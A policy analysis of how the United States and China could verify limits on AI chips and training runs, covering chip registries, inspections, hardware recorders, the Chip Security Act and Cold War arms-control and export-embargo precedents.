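The United States and China could begin counting each other's AI chips with inspectors, cameras and factory records, all of which exist today. Checking what the chips compute is harder, and most of the equipment for it exists only as designs. Distrust complicates both jobs, since American companies design nearly all the world's AI chips and the best-developed way of tracking them is intended to catch smugglers who take them to China.

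### What inspectors would need to know

Each side would need to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are, and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly by RAND researchers, describes two basic ways to cheat. A country could lie about what its declared data centres are doing, or leave some chips out of its declaration. Inspectors have to guard against both, because a country that cheats will use whichever method is harder to detect.

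To verify a compute cap, inspectors only need to know how many chips there are and where they are. To verify a training-run limit, they also need to know what the chips have been used for, because the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. A training-run limit is therefore harder to verify, though it probably has the best chance of suiting both governments.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 methods on a scale from usable now to speculative. He found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The main groups of methods compare as follows, with readiness as the researchers judge it:

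| Method | Trust needed in the chip's maker | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | Little | Low: reveals owners and locations | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Little | High for chipmakers | Basic monitoring possible now, full tracking fairly soon |
| Inspection of data centres | Little | High: foreigners enter the building | Possible now |
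| Recorders inside the chips | A great deal | High, unless encryption hides the details | Years of research, then years to replace old chips |
| Recorders outside the chips | Little, but both sides must trust the recorders | High, with the same exception | Designs exist, with research problems unsolved |

### Counting the chips

Each government, or each company with a large cluster, would first declare what chips it has and where it keeps them. A registry would then assign every chip an ID and track it from the factory until its owner destroys it. Baker and colleagues consider such a declaration much less sensitive than a record of how the chips are used, which would include a developer's models and code. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

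Inspectors can test a long list by sampling it. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing and the inspectors check k chips at random, then

**chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)^k**

If 1 per cent of the chips have gone elsewhere, 300 checks will expose the diversion 95 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of a stock of 2 million is 20,000 chips, so inspectors would need more checks to find smaller diversions.

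In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest a way to check chips without visiting the site. The US government would request particular chips by serial number, and their foreign owner would have to send them to the nearest American embassy or trade office within a day or two. They expect this to be highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. In a mutual version, Chinese consulates could request chips from American data centres.

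A registry also needs complete production records. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until it reached a monitored data centre. A factory whose output nobody could track would have to stop production. They think such tracking is feasible today because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

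Factory inspectors would not need to trust the chip's designer, because they would be counting the chips that leave the factory. But Chinese inspectors could enter TSMC's plants in Taiwan only with permission from Taiwan's government, which Beijing does not recognise, so a third party might have to do the counting.

### Chips that American records miss

American sales records don't cover chips made in China. The US government can ask Nvidia how many H200s it has sold, but it has no such access to Huawei's sales records. Inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories, and they would arrive years after production began. Baker and colleagues think investigators could perhaps trace many existing chips, but expect this to be difficult. At the output estimated for 2026, each additional year of production would add more than 600,000 H100-equivalents to the stock inspectors had to trace.

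The chip controls have made this harder by creating a stock of smuggled chips, whose owners have a strong reason to keep them off a list that Washington will read. Declaring the chips would expose the buyers and their supply networks, but leaving them out would put China in breach from the first day. The stock is also large enough to matter, because the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate could together complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days on the assumptions used earlier. In practice, the chips are probably scattered among many owners.

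An agreement would therefore probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Washington would have to promise not to use the declarations to prosecute suppliers or tighten the controls, and Beijing would have to believe it.

### Inspecting known sites and finding hidden ones

Inspectors at a data centre would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and install cameras in housings that would reveal tampering. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Inspectors would need to watch for fake equipment. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and used dummy servers with false labels to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works.

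Visits to declared sites are not enough. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq, which is partly why they missed a secret weapons programme. Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, because a large one needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, sites look more and more like ordinary commercial buildings. If a state does try to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. Their 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

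Whether such a site matters depends on the limit. On the earlier assumptions, the figures are:

| Training-run limit | Hidden H100s needed to break it in 90 days | Time 10,000 hidden H100s would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 320 | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,200 | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 32,000 | 289 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 320,000 | 8 years |

A high limit is much easier to verify than a low one. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on sites large enough for satellites to find. At 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, they would also have to look for sites with only a few hundred chips. The draft would therefore require owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and to let inspectors confirm that it stayed off.

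People who work on AI projects can reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google for Gemini. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. But a small, closely watched team might keep a secret, and teams will shrink if AI does more of the research. Talking to foreign inspectors would probably also be riskier for a Chinese engineer than for an American one.

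### Recording what the chips do

Suppose a developer declares that a data centre spent a month serving customers. To check this from inside the chips, inspectors would rely on security features that already exist in some form. A chip can block unapproved system software at startup, and it can use a secret key to sign a statement about the program it ran. If every chip signed such a statement for every job, inspectors could add them up and see whether any run had exceeded the limit.

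This method gives the most detailed view, but it works only if the chip's reports are accurate. Washington might trust Nvidia's chips but would not trust Huawei's, and Beijing has the opposite problem. Chips also have unintended flaws. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies, and that makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

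Some chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not for use against a hostile owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2034.

The alternative is to leave the chips alone and attach recorders to the data centre. In outline, it would work like this:

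1. The developer declares each large job and keeps the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model.
2. Power meters record how hard the chips are working, and network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between machines.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the declared jobs at random and run them again in a secure building, to see whether they get the same results.
4. They compare the work declared with the work the meters recorded, and look for missing chip time.

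Both sides would guard a secure building. The inspecting country would supply and run the computers inside, while the host would control what information left. The inspectors could then check whether a computing job complied with the rules without taking the model out of the building.

Recorders of this kind can work with existing chips from any maker, but they estimate what the chips are doing from the outside, with a margin of error. This margin matters more in the country with more chips. Suppose inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the compute in each country. The missing 5 per cent of a Chinese stock of 2 million H100-equivalents would be 100,000 chips, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in 289 days. The five largest American owners have about 14 million, so the missing 5 per cent would be 700,000, enough to reach the same total in 41 days. Either country would have to coordinate those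 chips across many sites without anyone noticing, but China would still need to monitor the United States more precisely than the United States would need to monitor China.

Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive check. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to send text to customers but too little for the groups to train a large model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. If such methods become good enough to train the best models, slow connections will no longer prevent a large training run.

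### The location checks in the Chip Security Act

Much of the practical work on checking chips serves the export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, which is the hardest to evade.

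With the signal method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the delay may come from the network. The check also does not cover chips in transit or in storage. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is tiny for an industry of this size. They also report that Nvidia is developing a version that would use its own servers.

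In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

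By November 2026 the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has yet to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

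### The H20 dispute

Beijing objected to tracking long before Congress was close to requiring it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider access or control a device) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control.

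The regulator published no technical evidence with its accusation, which came while Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20 for other reasons. Nvidia's denial is just as hard for an outsider to confirm, since a good backdoor would go undetected. But the Chinese concern about where tracking might lead is reasonable. The Chip Security Act would let Washington locate a chip but not disable it. Infobae reports that Foster plans a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences could presumably stop a chip from working by withholding one, which is close to the power the regulator said it feared.

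### From enforcing a ban to verifying a limit

A location check for a ban only has to establish whether a restricted chip is in China. Under a mutual limit, both countries would be allowed chips, and each would need to count the other's. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, so it would not help Beijing count chips in Texas or Washington count Huawei's. China would also have to rely on servers run by Nvidia and on secret keys inside chips that Nvidia designed. The two governments could put the servers under joint control, but China would still have to trust that the tracking feature did nothing else.

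Export enforcement may still help a later agreement. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it lets governments test methods that a treaty could use. Their argument is most convincing for registries, sampling and inspections, which don't depend on who made the chip. Scher and Thiergart say export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace sweeping bans, which would give Beijing a reason to accept the checks in return for chips.

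Any mutual system would do better to start with equipment both sides can inspect. Baker and colleagues recommend that both countries use the same simple recorders, built to a published design. The host could scan each device, take a random sample apart, and physically limit how much information the devices send out. The inspecting country could also examine the devices and seal them against tampering.

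*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for data centres that does not require the two sides to trust the same processor. All data entering or leaving the data centre would pass through the gateway. It would calculate hashes of the data, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical cable would give the host an identical copy of the signal to the inspectors, so the host could check that nothing else had been sent.

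Later, the inspectors would pick hashes at random and ask the host to produce the original data in a secure facility. If the host had changed its records, they would no longer match the hashes. By the same sampling formula, 3,200 checks would give the inspectors a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that had misreported one record in a thousand.

The gateway is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would have to keep data from leaving by another route, and other inspectors would still have to look for undeclared sites.

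The gateway could monitor a data centre of Huawei chips as easily as one of Nvidia chips, but inspectors would find it harder to repeat the Huawei jobs. They would have to use chips they don't trust or ask the host to convert the programs for other hardware. They would also find it harder to judge whether any computing time was unaccounted for, because they would be unsure how fast Huawei's chips really are.

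### McGuire's objection

Chris McGuire claims no agreement with China to limit AI could be verified. His plan relies on superior American models to help Washington catch cheating, so he presumably means verification is impossible while the two countries' AI capabilities are close. The papers largely support him on a training-run limit signed today. Baker and colleagues think both sides could probably evade the technical checks, inside or outside the chips, until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they studied need years of research before they can be used.

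The papers suggest that verification is possible in principle, at least for some limits. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed inspectors in, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could already count the chips at declared sites, and a high limit on the size of training runs would leave them fewer hidden sites to worry about.

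None of these proposals has been tested against a determined government, and one that looks plausible on paper may fail against a state intelligence service. Several of their authors hope for an international agreement, which may make them optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

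Verification can be imperfect, though, as long as each government is confident enough that it would discover a serious breach in time to respond. The export controls raise the level of confidence Washington needs, as the earlier bargaining example showed.

The controls may also reduce the time to develop better checks. Ansari warns that registries and factory monitoring are practical only while a few companies make the world's advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last. If the controls speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, more chips will come from factories that foreign inspectors have never entered. Washington and Beijing could start by funding the verification research that Chinese and Western scientists requested in Venice, and by testing the same recorder in one data centre in each country. Neither step would require limiting compute or changing the chip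 controls.

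## Have rivals agreed arms limits while one embargoed the other's technology?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed all their main arms treaties while Western governments refused to sell the Soviet bloc their best computers and machine tools. In the 1990s China promised to restrict its missile exports if the United States lifted sanctions on computers and satellites. Rivals can therefore negotiate limits during an embargo. These cases are weaker evidence that rivals could agree to limit compute, because the superpowers limited missiles, not computers, and China's promises did not cover the missiles it kept for itself.

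### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

Western governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work on 1 January 1950. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, CoCom's members probably never put their agreement in writing and had no means of enforcing it. Their three lists covered weapons, nuclear materials and equipment, and industrial goods with military uses. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which included computers.

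The embargo was in force when the two superpowers signed these four agreements:

| Agreement | What it limited | Balance between the two sides | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | The US had several times as many warheads | Its own instruments, with no inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, May 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites and 200 interceptors each | Equal limits | Satellites and other instruments |
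| SALT Interim Agreement, May 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years | The Soviet Union had more launchers, the US more warheads and bombers | Satellites and other instruments |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, December 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The Soviet Union had more, and destroyed 1,846 to America's 846 | Inspections of bases, and permanent monitoring at a missile plant in each country |

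CoCom's list hardly changed in response to the first three. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate of 161 items in August 1965, 156 in September 1969 and 151 in September 1972, four months after the two Moscow agreements. But members granted more exceptions. The value of the sales they approved rose from $19 million in 1969 to $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977, and computers made up much of the increase.

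Richard Nixon used this trade as an inducement. He blocked several Commerce Department attempts to shorten the American export control list because he wanted better Soviet behaviour on other issues first, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. As relations improved, the United States and its allies approved a large semiconductor factory for the Soviet Union, and American companies sold it some highly advanced computers. The prospect of such sales may have made the 1972 agreements easier to reach.

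The other two treaties suggest that looser controls weren't essential. The superpowers signed the test ban well before the relaxation of the 1970s and the INF Treaty well after it. By the mid-1970s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using better relations as cover for a military build-up, and a Pentagon-commissioned report in 1976 called for stricter controls on technology, according to Phenomenal World's review of a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige. CoCom was still redefining its limits on computers in June 1990, according to the National Academies, and did not close until 1994.

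The embargo affected the Soviet Union but had little effect on the numbers in the arms treaties. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that changes in Western controls on computers in the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. CoCom's weapons list did include missiles, but the Soviet Union built its own. Its negotiators could therefore accept a ceiling on launchers knowing that their country could reach it without Western help, and could exceed it if the treaty collapsed.

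The sides did not need equal forces either. The test ban restricted testing, not the number of warheads, so they did not have to settle the American lead in warheads first. The 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. The United States could accept this because it was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Even so, many in Congress disliked the numbers, and Congress asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

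The INF Treaty is the closest precedent for an equal ceiling that requires one side to give up more. The Soviet Union destroyed over twice as many missiles as the United States to reach the shared limit of zero. But it kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, whereas American companies under an equal compute cap would have to retire most of the chips they use for all their work.

Negotiators also chose limits they could check. Before the 1963 test ban, Moscow had offered two or three inspections a year of suspected underground tests, and Washington wanted about seven. They settled the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. In 1972 they limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. The Soviet Union did not let American inspectors into its missile bases until 1988.

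### Did agreement require the Cuban Missile Crisis?

McGuire, who used to work on arms control with Russia at the State Department, writes that US–Russian nuclear talks "produced zero substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis" of October 1962. Within ten months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed to set up a hotline and signed the test ban. If he is right that the crisis made agreement possible, a limit on compute might have to wait for a comparable crisis over AI, unless his own strategy of maximum pressure works first.

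The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a nuclear restriction with on-site inspection almost three years before the Cuban missile crisis and nearly ten years into CoCom's embargo. On 1 December 1959, they and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent and gives members' observers free access to every station at any time.

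McGuire could reply that the Antarctic Treaty required little sacrifice from either superpower. Neither had much reason to test bombs there, and inspectors would see mostly scientific huts. It was also a 12-country treaty about Antarctica and did not come out of the nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those talks did coincide with a pause in testing that began in late 1958, but the pause was voluntary, and the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961.

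The history of the test ban is a better objection. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union rejected it but accepted much the same terms a year later. The crisis seems to have made leaders on both sides more willing to sign, but the text came from earlier talks that had appeared fruitless.

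Two smaller AI scares, the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face, came before the official dialogue and the incident channel, which is roughly equivalent to the 1963 US–Soviet hotline. Neither government has a draft limit on compute ready to offer the other after a worse scare.

### China's promises on missile exports

CoCom's embargo covered China too, and from the Korean War until 1957 its rules for China were stricter than those for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, Washington loosened its own controls to win China as a partner against Moscow. The value of American export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, according to Phenomenal World. The Reagan administration also offered more high-tech trade if China would stop selling missiles to the Middle East.

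The next two presidents, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, made the same kind of offer, usually after imposing sanctions. Both wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), voluntary guidelines from 1987 for restricting missile exports. The guidelines are strictest for missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, roughly what a simple nuclear weapon requires.

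In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over missile-related transactions by two Chinese companies and stopped licensing sales of high-performance computers, satellites and space technology to China. Secretary of State James Baker negotiated an understanding in Beijing that November, and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen confirmed in a letter on 1 February 1992 that China would follow the missile control guidelines, according to the State Department's *China's Adherence to Missile Control Guidelines* (1992). China agreed to apply them to its M-9 and M-11 missiles. The United States lifted the sanctions on 23 March (Morse, *US Lifts Missile Sanctions on China*, 1992).

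The bargain lasted 17 months, until August 1993, when the Clinton administration concluded that Chinese organisations had sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions. China's deputy foreign minister told the American ambassador that China had no alternative but to reconsider its commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Threatens to End Commitment to Arms Trade Curbs*. Serious negotiations did not begin for another year.

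On 4 October 1994 the two governments agreed that Washington would lift the sanctions and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles in the restricted class. The terms were tighter than those of 1992. China accepted a complete ban on these exports, whereas the guidelines only create a strong presumption against them. It also agreed that missiles would be judged by their "inherent capability", according to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), so a seller could no longer escape the ban by advertising a shorter range or lighter payload than the missile could manage. Wolfsthal, in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, wrote that "history repeated itself", since Washington had again lifted sanctions in return for a promise.

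It happened a third time in November 2000, when China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of goods that its companies could export only with a licence. Less than an hour later, Washington announced that it would resume considering applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. It also waived sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). On 1 September 2001, Washington sanctioned another Chinese company for supplying missile technology to Pakistan, and those sanctions again blocked satellite exports (Congressional Research Service 2001).

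Part of the dispute was over what China had accepted. The MTCR has guidelines, which set out the policy, and an annex, which lists the components and materials it covers. According to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), the State Department described China in 1996 as committed to both, but a Senate report in 2000 said the department had told Congress that China had accepted only the guidelines. If China had accepted only the guidelines, a Chinese company could sell missile parts without clearly breaking its government's promise. China published its own control list, modelled on the MTCR's, in August 2002, two months before a presidential summit. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

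The promises still seem to have changed what China sold. Lincy (2021) testified that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after China's commitments of the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to official American sources, the Chinese government no longer transfers complete missile systems itself. But Chinese companies still sell equipment and materials, and the State Department said in April 2026 that they were the main source of a range of goods for Iran's ballistic missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the department has also found that China failed to keep its promise of November 2000.

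The American government is a party to this dispute and also the main source of evidence, because the agreements had no inspectors or neutral body to judge violations. It is unclear how much the Chinese government knew about the sales. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that Beijing had not put enough effort into stopping them, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". A compute limit would raise the same question, since private companies own many of the chips and each government would have to make its own companies comply.

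China also tightened its rules on nuclear exports while Washington was withholding nuclear technology. The two governments signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified that China was helping to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities without international safeguards, and the next year it issued export rules and promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Bill Clinton told Congress in January 1998 that China had made substantial progress.

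The missile and nuclear cases are the best support for a trade of chips for limits, because Beijing made promises and Washington gave access to technology. But a bargain was easier to reach in those cases than it would be over chips. In 1993 American officials told China that they could waive the sanctions if it accepted a binding missile agreement, so Beijing knew what it had to do. The United States hasn't offered to end the chip controls on any terms. China was also giving up some foreign sales, a much smaller sacrifice than limiting its own AI development would be.

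### Limits on China's own weapons

China accepted a limit on its nuclear programme when it was far behind the United States. It stopped testing in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. By then it had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse limits while it thinks it can catch up. The treaty is some evidence against this, because a test ban makes it harder to design better warheads. But it isn't decisive, because China completed a last series of tests before signing and neither country has ratified the treaty. The State Department has since questioned whether China has completely stopped testing.

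Beijing has been much less willing to discuss how many weapons it has, and argues that the United States and Russia should first cut their far larger arsenals. It still sent officials to Washington in November 2023 for talks on arms control and non-proliferation, the first such talks in almost five years, although the chip controls had been in force for more than a year. On 17 July 2024 the Foreign Ministry said China was suspending the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

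Beijing is therefore willing to break off security talks over a separate American policy. It has not done so over chips so far, even when Washington restricted remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The suspension was also selective. Four months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, while American arms sales to Taiwan continued. Beijing may have thought withholding nuclear talks would put some pressure on Washington, which wanted them more than Beijing did.

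### The battleship ratio of 1922

The best precedent for a limit that openly left one country behind is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons.

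Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams, so the American delegation knew Tokyo would settle for less than it demanded. In return for the lower ratio, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it harder for their larger navies to fight near Japan. The treaty also ended a naval race Japan could not afford. The United States had begun a huge building programme, and without a treaty Japan might have ended up well below 60 per cent.

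A Chinese government that expected to fall further behind could find a freeze on chips attractive for the same reason. Like Japan, it would probably want compensation elsewhere.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Governments told each other the size of the new ships they were building, and battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build in a few large shipyards. The limits on battleships held reasonably well, but the countries competed by building cruisers instead, which the treaty did not limit in number. Some of Japan's heavy cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons per cruiser. A compute treaty that counted only the best AI chips would similarly encourage both countries to build more of the next best.

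Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and their influence grew in the 1930s. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

An embargo did not cause this collapse. Before 1940, the American government had no legal power to control peacetime exports of military value, and companies could sell Japan almost anything, according to the National Academies. Japan's military industry seems to have benefited considerably, and when Congress debated peacetime export controls in 1949, members remembered the sales as a mistake. An unequal limit can therefore collapse even when the weaker side has free access to the stronger side's technology.

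Two years' notice was useful in the 1930s because a battleship took longer than that to build. It would be much less useful for compute, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.6-fold a year and at that rate would grow nearly sevenfold in two years.

### What carries over to AI compute

The Cold War cases had separate negotiations for weapons and trade. The United States could sell the Soviet Union a computer without changing the number of missiles either side had. With compute, the two negotiations would merge, because any chips the United States sold to China would count towards China's ceiling, and withholding chips would make that ceiling harder to reach. The United States could effectively change the terms of a treaty after signing it by adjusting its export licences, a worry the Soviet Union never had about missiles.

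The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest precedent for limiting a good that other countries also withhold. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections, and in return they were supposed to get access to civilian nuclear technology. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby suggested a similar bargain in which the United States and China would help supply AI to other countries that agreed not to use it in dangerous, open forms. McGuire thought parts of the idea could work even during fierce competition, but noted that China did not join the nuclear treaty until 1992. It joined as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, which could keep their weapons. China would presumably insist on similar standing in any AI treaty rather than give up large models in return for access.

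Unlike nuclear missiles, AI chips are also commercial goods, and limiting them could disrupt services that customers pay for. CoCom's industrial list is therefore a better guide to the pressures on a compute cap. By the 1970s, the United States had the strictest controls of any member but was also requesting about half of the exceptions, partly because its companies led the world in computers. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. If companies could win that many exceptions to an embargo on their country's main enemy, they would probably press just as hard for exceptions to a cap on their own data centres.

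Rivals can also make exceptions to an embargo for safety technology. According to RAND, the United States shared its locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union but decided against sharing them with Pakistan, for fear that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness. McGuire accepts this kind of cooperation but opposes any sale of chips, and points out that the superpowers never helped each other build nuclear weapons. His comparison treats AI chips as weapons, while Beijing and the companies that use the chips for online shopping would say they are closer to the computers that Washington sold to Moscow in the 1970s.

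The 1972 freeze worked partly because each superpower was ahead in something. The United States leads in chips by every measure, so a treaty covering only compute would have nothing to balance that lead. McGuire lists possible Chinese advantages, including more energy, more data and faster deployment, but negotiators would struggle to convert any of these into a number of chips.

The 1963 test ban might be a better model. It set the same rule for two unequal powers, restricting a dangerous activity but leaving their existing weapons alone. A limit on training runs would likewise restrict both countries' training but let them keep their chips. The superpowers kept competing under the test ban by testing underground, and the United States and China could keep competing under a training-run limit by running more experiments and serving more customers. But a training-run limit would be harder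 to verify. Other countries can detect radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere thousands of kilometres away, whereas a large training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre.
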